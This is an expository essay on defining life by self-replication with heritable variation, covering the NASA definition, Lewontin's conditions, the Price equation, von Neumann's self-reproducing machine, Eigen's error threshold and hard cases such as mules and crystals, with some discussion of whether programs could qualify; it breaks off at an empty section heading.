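# Self-Replicating Information with Mutation as a Criterion for Life, and Its Application to Artificial Systems

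## The proposal that life is what evolves, and where it comes from

Many biologists hold that a thing is alive if it copies itself, passes its differences on to its copies, and can therefore evolve by natural selection. This proposal, called the evolutionary criterion, competes with older ideas that define life by a particular chemistry, by metabolism, or by a list of features such as growth, movement and response to stimulation. It does not specify what a living thing must be made of, so it often comes up in debates about whether a computer program could be alive.

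A bacterium is the standard case. *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, carries a text of a few million chemical letters in its DNA. Before the cell divides, it copies the text, and each daughter cell receives one copy. The daughters resemble the parent because they build themselves from the same text, and this resemblance is called inheritance. The copying is very accurate, but it occasionally introduces a wrong letter. Such a change, called a mutation, matters because the cell's descendants copy the wrong letter as faithfully as the rest.

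Most mutations do nothing or do harm, but suppose one lets a gut bacterium survive an antibiotic. When the drug arrives, its neighbours die while it keeps dividing, and soon most of the bacteria in that gut carry the mutation. The population has changed by natural selection, because an inherited difference affected how many descendants each cell left. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (Koh and Ling, 2013), a paper on whether programs can be alive, uses *E. coli* as its obvious example of a living thing and cites experiments in which it adapted to salt, food additives and antibiotics.

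Almost any definition of life includes the bacterium. The distinctive claim of the evolutionary criterion is that the bacterium is alive because it copies itself and evolves, while feeding, swimming and sensing are abilities that happened to evolve.

### From the gene to a definition of life

The modern form of the idea goes back to Hermann J. Muller, the American geneticist who showed in the 1920s that X-rays cause mutations. Muller noticed that a gene can change and still bring about its own copying, so that the copies carry the change. Many other chemicals speed up their own formation, but they usually lose that ability when altered at random. Muller therefore considered the gene, rather than the cell around it, the basis of life. Once there were genes that copied their own errors, he reasoned, natural selection could build the rest of the organism. Mix (2014), which sorts scientific definitions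 of life into types, groups Muller's view with the later NASA definition under "imperfect self-replication".

Several scientists then turned the idea into a definition. The wordings and attributions below come second-hand from Koh and Ling, who reprint them mostly from collections by the biologists Radu Popa and Marcello Barbieri.

| Year | Attributed to | What is alive | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
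| 1959 | Norman Horowitz | living matter | "mutability, self-duplication and heterocatalysis" |
| 1961 | Alexander Oparin | any system | "capable of replication and mutation" |
| 1966 | Hermann J. Muller | any entity | "multiplication, variation and heredity" |
| 1975 | John Maynard Smith | any population of entities | "multiplication, heredity and variation" |
| 1994 | NASA working definition | a chemical system | "capable of undergoing Darwinian Evolution" |

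Horowitz, a geneticist who later designed one of the life-detection experiments on the Viking Mars landers, at first required heterocatalysis as well as copying and mutation. Heterocatalysis is the power to drive chemical reactions other than one's own copying, as genes do when they direct the making of proteins. By 1986 he had dropped this condition and equated life with "the possession of genetic properties". He argued that a system that mutates freely and reproduces its mutations will almost inevitably evolve in directions that preserve it, and that given enough time it will acquire the complexity and apparent purpose that people recognise as life. The definition doesn't need to include these other features because they result from copying and mutation.

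The 1961 sentence credited to Oparin may well report a view he meant to dispute. Oparin, a Soviet biochemist, is famous for arguing that droplets with a primitive chemistry of their own came before genes, and the same table credits him with a much broader account in 1924 that included structure, metabolism and response to stimulation.

Muller and the British evolutionary biologist Maynard Smith name the same three properties but apply them to different things. Muller's formula covers any single entity that has them, while Maynard Smith's covers a population that has them and counts an organism as alive because it belongs to such a population. The change is sensible because evolution happens to populations of bacteria, not to individual ones. It also gives defenders of the criterion a way to respond to the case of the mule, which is plainly alive but leaves no offspring.

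### The NASA working definition

The best-known version of this proposal defines life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". People usually credit the definition to Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who studies the origin of life, but he denies having coined it. In an interview with Mullen (2013), *Forming a Definition for Life*, he traced it to a panel of twelve that was advising NASA in about 1992 on exobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth. The panel had been discussing how to look for life and make it, and eventually asked what life was. Joyce thinks he suggested "self-sustaining chemical system", and the rest came out of the group's discussion. The panel didn't vote on the definition, and its plan remained an internal document. The definition reached print because Joyce referred to it in his foreword to a 1994 collection of classic papers, *Origins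 of Life: The Central Concepts*, which later writers cited.

The foreword gave the NASA definition four sentences. *The Origin, Extension, and Future of the “NASA Definition” of Life* (Cowing, 2026) reports that the only defence of it since then is an online interview with Joyce. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak mistakenly told the interviewer Vikas Shah that Joyce had chaired the panel; Joyce names Dick Young as its chair. NASA does not treat the definition as official. Its *Life on Other Planets* describes the definition as non-binding and adds that NASA does not design missions or research projects by it.

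Still, the panel argued over each term, and Joyce's explanations are more interesting than the bare sentence.

Most of the definition's content is in the phrase "Darwinian evolution", which requires self-replication, mutation, inheritance and variation in form and function. Joyce holds that it also requires metabolism, at least in the minimal sense that copying needs a flow of energy-rich materials turning into energy-poor ones. He treats locomotion, compartments and photosynthesis as adaptations, which a living system may or may not have.

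Darwinian evolution also excludes mutations chosen in advance for their effects, as the chemist Steven Benner (2010) points out in *Q&A*. He argues that if parents could write helpful genes into their children, humanity would begin to escape Darwinian evolution and so, by this definition, would no longer count as life. He takes that as a reason to start looking for a better definition. His conclusion seems too quick, because the definition requires only the capacity for Darwinian evolution, and a species that edits its genes could stop editing them and evolve as before. But it is fair to ask whether a designed change can take the place of a mutation, and the question is pressing when the definition is applied to machines.

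The word "capable" means that an observer doesn't have to watch evolution happen. The philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba had objected that explorers on Mars would need to wait years for a suspected organism to evolve. Benner answers that they could instead look for the structures that evolution requires. He argues that a genetic molecule in water must have a repeating electric charge along its backbone for its sequence to change without disrupting its physical behaviour, and that a probe could search for such a molecule.

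How capable a system must be is harder to settle. Joyce's laboratory built a set of RNA enzymes that copy one another and evolve, with all the necessary information inside the system, but he does not call it alive because it has not produced any new function. Some colleagues would add "open-ended" to the definition. Joyce thinks that is too strong, since a large enough asteroid would end evolution on Earth too. He prefers "broadly pluripotential" but concedes that nobody can say how broad is broad enough, so the definition is partly a matter of degree.

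The word "system" places the capacity for Darwinian evolution in a population or an ecology, much as Maynard Smith did, so a lone organism that is dying or unable to find a mate is not a counterexample to the definition. But this makes the definition's grammar somewhat awkward. In *The essence of life*, Ma would split the sentence in two, arguing that "self-sustaining" describes an individual and "Darwinian evolution" describes a lineage.

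"Self-sustaining" has caused the most confusion, and its defenders explain it differently. Every organism takes in energy or matter from outside, so the term cannot mean doing without food. Benner reports that the panellists meant a living thing must not depend on an intelligent keeper to provide for it. Joyce interprets the term to mean that all the information the system needs in order to evolve must be part of the system and subject to evolution itself. His example is RNA that evolves in a test tube while proteins supplied from outside copy it. Those proteins evolved in viruses and cells and cannot evolve in the tube, so they amount to "information for free". On his account, the proteins would also have to evolve as part of the system before it could count as alive.

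The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. A laboratory strain of bacteria that would die without a technician's care would fail on Benner's reading but pass on Joyce's, because it contains all its own hereditary information. A virus passes on Benner's reading because it needs no one to tend it, but fails on Joyce's because it uses the host cell's copying machinery. The choice of reading matters a good deal for an artificial system, which may depend on people for both its upkeep and its design.

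The remaining word, "chemical", limited the panel's subject more than it expressed a finding. Computer-based artificial life was new at the time, and the members discussed whether life could be "just bits in the aether". Their plan encouraged studies of artificial life as far as they helped explain chemical life. But NASA did not expect to find supercomputers on Mars, Joyce said, so for NASA's purposes the panel kept to chemistry. Benner gives the word more weight, as an expression of what he and others believe about which kinds of life are possible. Mullen's introduction to the Joyce interview quotes the definition without the word.

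### A definition by counting words

In 2011 Edward Trifonov, a biologist at the University of Haifa, tried instead to derive a definition of life from 123 published ones. He reasoned that each must have a point, though they often conflicted, and that their authors, who lived across two centuries, might agree if they could be brought together. He counted the words in the definitions and grouped those with similar meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* lists nine groups: energy, matter, system, chemical, environment, evolution, complexity, reproduction and ability. Trifonov then looked for the smallest set of groups that covered the rest, settled on reproduction and evolution, and defined life as "self-reproduction with variations".

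The journal that published the paper invited other scientists to comment. The sharpest reply came from the biologist Yuri Zhuravlev (2012), in *Definition by Means of Indefiniteness*. He argued that statistics cannot reveal a feature that is absent from the sample, so if past authors all missed something essential about life, counting their words will not reveal it. He added that the counts did not produce the result, because after tallying the words, Trifonov chose among the groups by how much each could include and gave no measure of that.

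Koh and Ling's table, drawn from the same two collections that Trifonov used, supports the worry about the sample. Of the 95 definitions from Popa, 40 are dated 2002, and Horowitz appears three times. The table also includes Trifonov's own 2002 statement that life is "an almost precise replication", which he had reached by studying early proteins. So he held a view very close to his conclusion before he counted the words in the definitions, and his own earlier definition may have been among them.

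Zhuravlev also had a counterexample, a soap bubble that splits into two smaller bubbles. The bubbles reproduce, loosely speaking, and they vary, but they cannot pass on their particular differences, and Trifonov's phrase, unlike Muller's or Maynard Smith's, does not mention heredity. Carl Zimmer reported other complaints in Txchnologist (2012). Popa doubted that consensus was the right goal, since it works against new theories however correct they are. The biologist Eugene Koonin thought "with variations" was redundant because physics rules out perfect copying. He saw too many errors as the real danger and would require an error rate low enough for replication to continue. Trifonov answered his commentators in the same issue, in *Definition of Life* (2012), and explained his approach further.

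The word count is good evidence of what scientists have tended to mention when they define life, but it adds almost nothing to Horowitz's 1986 argument about life itself.

### Two kinds of definition

In the same exchange, Szostak called attempts to define life irrelevant to research on its origin. Yet in his conversation with Shah, he called the NASA wording "a perfectly adequate operational definition". The two remarks are compatible because people ask for two kinds of definition.

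An operational definition guides a search. In Benner's example, a chemist can identify water by checking that it freezes at 0°C, boils at 100°C and has a density of one gram per cubic centimetre. A theoretical definition states what makes a thing what it is. Water is defined this way as a molecule of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, which has meaning only within a theory of atoms. Philosophers usually want necessary and sufficient conditions, which every living thing meets and nothing else does. One counterexample refutes a definition of this kind, whereas an operational definition with several can still be useful if it directs searchers to the right places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes NASA's definition as operational. Brack (2025), in *Reflections on Keywords*, sympathises with Szostak's impatience but insists that scientists must specify what they are trying to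 make in a laboratory or find with a space probe. *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* observes that ordinary biology manages without any definition. The pressure for one comes from fields such as astrobiology and artificial life, where researchers cannot just point to the organisms.

Read operationally, the NASA definition has no bearing on computers. The word "chemical" limits it to what a Mars mission is looking for, and is not evidence that programs cannot be alive. The evolutionary criterion in its theoretical form does have consequences for programs. If copying with heritable variation is what makes a bacterium alive, then anything else that copies itself with heritable variation is alive too, unless there is a good reason for an exception. Koh and Ling accept this for some computer viruses, which they judge to be as alive as bacteria, but not for songs and scientific papers,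 which also spread and change. Other candidates include programs bred to compete in computer memory, AI systems that learn, and families of AI models descended from one another. Which of these artificial systems meet the criterion, and can it be applied to them in a principled way, or does each verdict depend on stretching its terms?

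## Copying, inheritance, mutation and selection defined

Whether an artificial system meets the evolutionary criterion depends on what counts as copying, inheritance and selection. Biologists have definitions of all three that don't refer to DNA or cells, so we can ask whether a program satisfies them without changing the definitions.

### Three conditions for evolution

The best-known definition comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions on a population:

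- Its members differ from one another (variation).
- Members with different features survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
- Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

While these conditions hold, he wrote, the population will evolve. He left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it could be genetic or cultural. He also did not require scarcity, which had led Darwin to the idea of natural selection. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, that strain makes up a growing share of the population. This is natural selection, even though neither strain deprives the other of resources.

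A flask of genetically identical bacteria can illustrate each condition on its own. Cells that have just divided are smaller than cells about to divide, which is variation, but small cells do not produce lineages of small cells. Every cell passes its DNA to its daughters, which is heredity, but the cells have no genetic differences to pass on. If someone spills half the flask down the sink, the spilled cells leave no descendants and the rest leave many, which is a difference in fitness unrelated to any feature of the cells.

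Any two of the conditions without the third are not enough. In *The evolution of replicators*, Szathmáry repeats Maynard Smith's example of fire. Fires vary in colour and heat, and they spread, but they lack heredity because a fire's character depends on its surroundings and not on whether a match or a burner lit it. A mutation with no effect on its carrier gives variation and heredity but no difference in fitness.

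The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that Lewontin's 1970 definition is too strict because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height then stops affecting reproduction. Lewontin's later versions require only that the trait be heritable.

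Counting offspring also fails as a measure of fitness when types reproduce at different speeds. Suppose type A splits in two every day and type B every two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but A doubles daily while B grows by a factor of only about 1.41 per day. Under a definition that counts only offspring, the two types would be equally fit, even though A makes up a growing share of the population.

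### The Price equation

In *Selection and Covariance* (1970), George Price introduced an equation that splits the change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything that happens in transmission.

Each parent has a trait value z and leaves w copies. If a parent either has the trait or lacks it, z is 1 or 0, and the average of z is the trait's frequency. Δz is the average value among a parent's copies minus the parent's own value, so it is zero when copying is faithful. Then:

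change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of copies per parent, and E means an average over all parents. The covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when parents with the trait leave more copies, on average, than parents without it.

In a hypothetical population of 100 programs, half carry a trait. Each carrier leaves three copies and each non-carrier leaves one, and then the originals disappear. One in ten of the carriers' copies loses the trait.

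- Selection: w̄ is 2. The average of w × z is 1.5, because half the programs score 3 and half score 0. The covariance is 1.5 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5, and dividing by 2 gives 0.25.
- Transmission: Δz is −0.1 for carriers and 0 for the others. The average of w × Δz is therefore −0.15, and dividing by 2 gives −0.075.

The frequency of the trait rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.675. A direct count gives the same result, because the carriers leave 150 of the 200 copies and 135 of those keep the trait.

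The equation also shows how a population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still not change. In an example of Godfrey-Smith's, three individuals have height 1 and three have height 2. Five of the six leave one offspring each, of their own height. The sixth, which is tall, leaves seven, of which four have height 2 and three have height 1. On average, tall individuals have more offspring and taller offspring, but mean height is 1.5 in both generations. The selection term is +0.25, and the transmission term is −0.25 because the individual with the most offspring did not reliably pass on its height.

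Frank (2012) argues in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the equation is useful because it separates selection from all other causes of change. He quotes critics of the equation, including Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is an identity, true of any two populations whose members can be matched as ancestors and descendants, and says he was probably the first to call it a tautology. He also grants that it cannot by itself follow a population over many generations. To do that for the 100 programs, one has to assume that the copy numbers and the rate of loss stay the same. The trait's frequency then rises to 0.85 and stops, because at that frequency the loss from miscopying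 exactly cancels the gain from selection.

The Price equation's generality is both useful and a problem for defining life. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists the only inputs it needs: an ancestor population, a descendant population, a trait value for each member, and a link from each descendant to an ancestor. Price himself thought that selection could act on collections of inanimate objects, so a positive covariance is not a sign of life.

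It is not even a sure sign of natural selection, because the arithmetic would be the same if the carriers in the example had left three copies each by luck. Godfrey-Smith considers a statistical fix, comparing actual with expected numbers of offspring, but rejects it because an expected number can also come about by accident. He instead requires that differences in the trait help cause the differences in reproduction. He defines evolution by natural selection as change due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction.

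He does not require variation to be random. Natural selection can act on changes biased towards being useful, though it then explains less of the result. This answers Benner's worry about parents who write helpful genes into their children, because natural selection can also act on designed changes if later copies inherit them and they affect how many copies there are.

### Replicators and reproducers

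"Copying" has a strict and a loose sense. The strict sense goes back to Richard Dawkins, the British biologist who introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a generalisation of "gene". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his later definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A page on a photocopier is a replicator under this definition. Dawkins called a replicator active if it influences its own chances of being copied, and the evolutionary criterion requires active replicators. He also expected a good replicator to produce many accurate copies and to last a long time in the form of those copies.

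A person is not a replicator in this sense, since a child is not a copy of either parent. But people do reproduce, and the philosopher James Griesemer proposed "reproducer" as the more basic idea. A reproducer uses parts of itself to make new things of its own kind, which then develop the ability to do the same. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is too narrow to require that parent and offspring share material, because a virus may pass on only the order of its units. He distinguishes simple reproducers, such as bacteria, which use their own machinery, from scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and chromosomes, which something else copies. He adds collective reproducers, whose parts can themselves reproduce. A program that relies on an operating system to duplicate its file would count as a scaffolded reproducer.

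Evolution does not strictly need replicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one entity of size 0.75 leaves three offspring with an average size of 0.85, while one of size 1 leaves four with an average of 0.9. Neither parent is copied accurately, and the larger parent's offspring are only slightly larger than the smaller parent's. The average size still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879, but only because the larger parent had more offspring. Some philosophers answer that this is selection mixed with a great deal of mutation, and that accurate copying shows the effect of selection alone. Either way, resemblance above chance is enough for some evolution to occur, though building up anything intricate takes much more accurate copying.

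### What "information" adds

Something must increase in amount to multiply, but many things multiply without passing on information. In *A New Replicator*, Zachar and Szathmáry (2010) give the example of pouring a glass of water into two glasses. Both portions closely resemble the original, but nothing has multiplied because there is no more water than before. Glycolaldehyde, a small sugar-like molecule, does multiply. In the formose reaction, one molecule of it takes up formaldehyde and ends as two molecules of glycolaldehyde. But no variant of glycolaldehyde would go through the same cycle and produce more of itself, so they call it a non-informational replicator and reserve "informational" for replicators that can pass on changes.

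DNA can pass on changes because its units can be arranged in different orders. Szathmáry notes that, to a good approximation, every sequence is equally stable and the same machinery copies them all. For the evolutionary criterion, "information" need only mean a sequence that could have been different and whose changes are preserved by copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that no formal theory of information, including Claude Shannon's theory of communication, has gained acceptance as an account of what genes carry. The criterion does not depend on such a theory, because it requires only that the order of units in the original determine the order in the copy.

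How much evolution is possible depends on how many different types of replicator there can be. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith call heredity limited when there are no more possible types than individuals in a realistic population, and unlimited when the types vastly outnumber the individuals. Suppose a replicator consists of 100 units, each of one of four kinds. If order matters, as in DNA, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible types, or about 10⁶⁰. If only the proportions matter, as in a droplet that passes on its mixture of fatty molecules, there are at most 176,851, and a population of droplets could produce them all, leaving no new types to evolve.

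A very short sequence has few possible variants, even if the order of its units is inherited. A strand of six units, for example, has only 4,096 possible sequences. Chemists have made short strands that copy themselves unit by unit, but Szathmáry classes their heredity as limited because long strands would stick to their copies and stop the process.

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, hold that life depends on replicators with unlimited heredity. This requirement is stricter than copying with variation and more definite than Joyce's "broadly pluripotential". However, it doesn't guarantee novelty, because most of the 10⁶⁰ sequences may do nothing useful.

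### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. He used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state at the same time, following the same fixed rule based on the states of their neighbours. Each cell had 29 possible states. The machine was a pattern in the grid, with a body and a long tape of coded symbols.

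A machine that builds from a description seems to face an endless regress. To build a complete offspring it needs a description of everything in the offspring, including the description, which would have to contain a description of itself, and so on. Von Neumann avoided this by using one description in two ways, as Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, explain. The machine goes through these steps:

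1. It reads the tape as instructions and builds a new body, cell by cell, in an empty part of the grid.
2. It goes through the tape again and copies the symbols one at a time, without carrying out what they describe.
3. It joins the copied tape to the new body, which can then repeat the process.

The tape describes only the body. It does not need to describe itself, because the parent copies it and gives the copy to the offspring.

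The double use of the tape also makes changes heritable. Suppose a stray event alters one symbol on a machine's tape. The machine's offspring will have an altered body, because the machine builds from the altered symbol, and an altered tape, because the machine copies that symbol too. All later generations will have both, unless the change ruins the parts that build or copy, in which case the line ends. If the change occurs while the machine is copying the tape, the offspring has a normal body and an altered tape, and the altered body first appears in the grandchild. But a machine with a damaged body that can still build will produce sound offspring, because the damage is not on the tape. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

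Nobody ran von Neumann's design until 1994. Agüera y Arcas's *Is Life a Form of Computation?* describes the emulation, in which a body of 6,329 cells with an instruction tape of 145,315 cells took 63 billion time steps to build one working clone. When run exactly as designed, the machine makes no mistakes, so it has heredity but no mutation, and a population of its clones would not evolve. It could still be called capable of evolving, since it would pass on a change if one occurred, but only if the source of the changes may lie outside the system.

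Computing power alone does not make self-replication possible. Cotler and colleagues proved this by constructing a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation but in which no active pattern can keep multiplying. Each computing element marks the cells it has visited, and any other element that enters marked territory halts, so information cannot pass from one element to another. Self-replication also requires a way to get the description into new territory.

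### The error threshold

Too much mutation destroys what selection has built up. In the example of the 100 programs, each carrier leaves three copies and 90% of them keep the trait, so a carrier leaves on average 2.7 copies with the trait for every one copy that a non-carrier leaves. The trait can therefore persist. If more than two-thirds of the copies lost the trait, a carrier would leave on average less than one copy that kept it, and the trait would die out despite its threefold advantage.

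In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen applied this reasoning to sequences, which offer more chances for error the longer they are. Let L be the number of symbols in the fittest sequence, u the chance of an error at each symbol, and A its advantage, meaning the number of copies it leaves for each copy that a rival leaves. The chance of copying all L symbols correctly is (1 − u) multiplied by itself L times, or (1 − u)ᴸ. The fittest sequence holds its place only if

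A × (1 − u)ᴸ > 1

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L < ln A / −ln(1 − u). When u is small, −ln(1 − u) is very nearly u, so the maximum length is about

ln A / u

With a twofold advantage and a 1% error rate, the longest sequence that selection can preserve is 0.693 / 0.01, or about 69 symbols. Copies of a longer sequence drift apart until the population is spread almost evenly over all possible sequences and the information is lost.

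In this formula, the length limit depends much more on accuracy than on advantage. Cutting the error rate to a tenth raises the limit from 69 symbols to 693, while doubling the advantage from twofold to fourfold raises it only to 139. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics* (2026) puts the error rate of copying without proofreading at between one in 100 and one in 1,000, which limits sequences to a few hundred to about a thousand units. This limit led Eigen to a paradox about the origin of life, which *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains. A long sequence needs machinery to correct its copying errors, but without that machinery the sequence stays too short to encode it.

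*The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich's paper on whether natural selection will shape AI, gives the raw error rate of DNA copying as one in 100,000 letters and reports that proofreading and repair in modern cells reduce it at least a hundredfold. With a twofold advantage, selection could preserve about 69,000 letters at the raw rate, far fewer than the few million in *E. coli*, and about 7 million at a rate a hundred times lower.

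These figures depend on strong assumptions, and Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) review the mathematics behind them in *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*. The model has one best sequence, and all the others are equally inferior to it. Sequences have a fixed length, and errors strike every symbol independently and at the same rate. The derivation ignores the rare copying errors that turn an inferior sequence back into the best one. It also treats the population as smooth proportions, which leaves out the chance effects of small numbers. The formula has been rigorously proved for this case, but Bratus and colleagues warn against using it for others, because the relation between length and error rate can differ, and some patterns of fitness have no threshold. In real genomes many mutations are harmless, so selection has to preserve only what matters to the organism,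 and a genome can be longer than the formula allows.

So 69 is an illustration, and applying it to a real organism or program would require checking the assumptions. The general lesson depends less on those assumptions. A system that copies itself with variation may still lose the variants that selection favors. In at least one case, Eigen's model shows how low the error rate must be to meet Koonin's requirement. The derivation does not depend on chemistry, and *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) studies the threshold in a population of simple abstract computers.

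### Clear and marginal cases

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. The entities whose offspring barely resembled them met the conditions, and so does a population whose copying errors soon destroy anything useful. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, therefore treats the conditions as a minimum. Any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection is a Darwinian population, but some are clear or "paradigm" cases and others are marginal. He places these populations in an abstract space with several dimensions. Four of the dimensions appear below, with examples at each end.

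| Dimension | Clear case | Marginal case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying fidelity | Offspring closely resemble parents, with occasional mutations | Offspring barely resemble parents |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | A small change usually makes a small difference to fitness | A small change often makes a drastic difference |
| Dependence of success on intrinsic features | A bacterium survives a drug because of its own mutation | A bacterium survives because it was not in the half of the flask that someone spilled |
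| Reproductive specialization | Only certain cells, such as eggs and sperm, found the next generation | There is no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest, as in slime moulds |

A fitness landscape is a map on which similar types lie close together and height represents fitness. A population can climb a smooth landscape through small changes that each improve fitness slightly. On a rugged landscape, most changes sharply reduce fitness, so selection has few beneficial variants to favor even if copying is excellent.

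Boudry and Friederich give further marginal cases. Empires grow at different rates because of their own strengths but have no clear births. Cells multiply inside an animal's body, but how many descendants each cell leaves does not depend on its fitness. Most computer viruses copy themselves without a source of mutation. Boudry and Friederich also count inheritance from a few parents as more Darwinian than the exchange of features between unrelated lines, which tangles the family tree.

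The list of dimensions is open to dispute. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that competition over reproduction is a core feature of the clear cases. Lewontin's two strains in plentiful broth evolve without competing for anything, so on this view they meet the minimum requirements but are not a clear case.

If the evolutionary criterion inherits these degrees, some systems will be neither definitely alive nor definitely not. That alone is no objection, since a definition can have borderline cases and still classify most things correctly. The lack of a single scale is a worse problem. One population may copy accurately on a rugged fitness landscape while another copies inaccurately on a smooth one, and Godfrey-Smith's scheme gives no way to decide which is more Darwinian overall.

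Degrees of being Darwinian also do not match ordinary judgements about what is alive. A human liver cell is alive, yet the cells of a body form a marginal Darwinian population. Bacteria have no separate reproductive cells and often pass genes between lineages, so they fall short of the paradigm in two ways, but nobody considers them less alive than mice. Godfrey-Smith's scale measures how a population evolves, so using it to measure life requires a separate argument.

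The best defence is probably to follow Maynard Smith and look beyond the individual case. The liver cell counts as alive because it belongs to a lineage of organisms that evolves in the full sense, regardless of what the surrounding cells do. The criterion then needs a cut-off for populations, and Lewontin's minimum is a poor choice. The 100 programs meet it, but they have only one trait with two states, and they can evolve no further once one state reaches a frequency of 0.85. Requiring unlimited heredity would exclude them, and requiring copying accurate enough to preserve the results of selection would also exclude populations that vary endlessly without accumulating anything.

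## Hard cases in nature and in the test tube

Critics say the evolutionary criterion excludes some things that are plainly alive and includes others that plainly are not. Their hard cases also raise the question of how much of its own copying a living thing must do.

### Living things that leave no offspring

A mule eats, grows, heals and eventually dies, but it is almost always sterile. The last member of a species that needs a mate cannot reproduce either. Lonesome George, the last known Pinta Island tortoise from the Galápagos, lived in captivity for about forty years without leaving offspring, yet everyone considered him alive until he died in 2012. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that NASA's definition might exclude mules while including viruses.

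The physicist Sean Carroll raised a harder case in *Do I Not Live?*, a Preposterous Universe blog post about Trifonov's three-word definition. If someone built an organism from scratch that was as complicated and lifelike as any on Earth today but could not reproduce, Carroll thinks it would be silly to deny that it was alive. He compares definitions based on reproduction to defining a taxi as a "yellow car" in a city where taxis are yellow and all other cars are blue. That definition would pick out every taxi in the city without capturing what a taxi is. He thinks a good definition of life has to mention an ongoing, complex material process far from equilibrium, meaning one that would run down without a supply of energy.

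The usual reply, following Maynard Smith and Joyce, is to apply the criterion to populations and lineages. An individual counts as alive because it belongs to a population or lineage that meets the criterion. On this view, a mule is alive because it descends from horses and donkeys, whose lineages evolve, and George was alive because he came late in a lineage that had evolved for millions of years.

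Appealing to descent lets the criterion count a mule as alive, but it doesn't distinguish a live mule from a dead one, since both have the same ancestors. To say which members of a lineage are currently alive, a defender needs a second idea, most obviously self-maintenance, the continual production and repair of an organism's own parts. The evolutionary criterion then explains what kind of thing life is, but not when a particular animal dies.

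The reply also makes being alive depend on history. Suppose Carroll's engineers build a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a mule. Only the original has parents and therefore belongs to a lineage, so under this reply the original is alive and the duplicate is not. Many biologists accept something similar for species, since an animal identical to a tiger but with no tiger ancestors would arguably not be a tiger, but it is much harder to accept for life.

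A defender could answer that the duplicate's cells divide and copy their DNA with occasional errors, so the animal contains an evolving population even if it never breeds. One reader of Carroll's post proposed a similar rule, that a thing is alive if its components are alive and reproduce, and accepted that societies and civilisations would then be alive too. The defender's answer covers any animal that heals by growing new cells. But the cells of a body are a marginal Darwinian population, so the whole animal would count as alive only because it contains one of the weaker cases of an evolving population. Carroll could also change the example to an organism that repairs itself without cell division.

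Under this criterion, that organism is lifeless, which seems a real drawback. Biologists can accept this, because every complex organism they know of got its complexity from evolution. It would be harder to accept if engineers began to build such organisms.

### Fire, crystals and clay

Fire multiplies but has no heredity, so the criterion excludes it. Crystals come slightly closer to meeting it. A salt crystal in strong brine grows, and if it breaks, each fragment grows too. But all the fragments have the same arrangement of atoms, which the brine would have produced without them. Sodium chlorate forms left-handed and right-handed crystals. In a stirred solution, the first crystal can shed fragments that pass its handedness to nearly all later crystals, but this inherited trait has only two possible states.

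From the 1960s the Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith argued that some crystals could inherit much more. Real crystals, including clays, contain irregularities such as misplaced atoms and faults in the stacking of layers. If a crystal repeated its pattern of faults as it grew and then split across the direction of growth, each piece would carry the pattern. Some patterns might make the clay grow faster or break more easily, and natural selection would favour them. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first genes were mineral crystals like these and that nucleic acids later replaced them.

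In 2007 Bart Kahr and colleagues tested the general idea with potassium hydrogen phthalate, which forms large crystals that split cleanly. They split "mother" crystals, used the pieces as seeds, and compared the defects in the daughters with those in the mothers. The daughters inherited the mothers' defects but also acquired many new ones, which outweighed the inherited ones. Kahr concluded that the crystals did not copy their defects accurately enough to pass information from one generation to the next. Phthalate is not a clay, and the experiment doesn't rule out every mineral, but no one has yet shown a natural crystal that does better.

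An artificial crystal copies information far more accurately. In 2012 Rebecca Schulman, Bernard Yurke and Erik Winfree grew ribbons from small DNA tiles, storing four bits in the order of the tiles across each ribbon. A ribbon repeated this order as it lengthened, and when the researchers broke it by force, each break exposed new ends for growth. The ribbons copied 99.98% of bits correctly, and after two generations 78% of the four-bit sequences were still correct. The criterion therefore excludes ordinary crystals because they have almost nothing to inherit, and Kahr's because they copied too badly, but it does not exclude crystals as such.

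### Xenobots and prions

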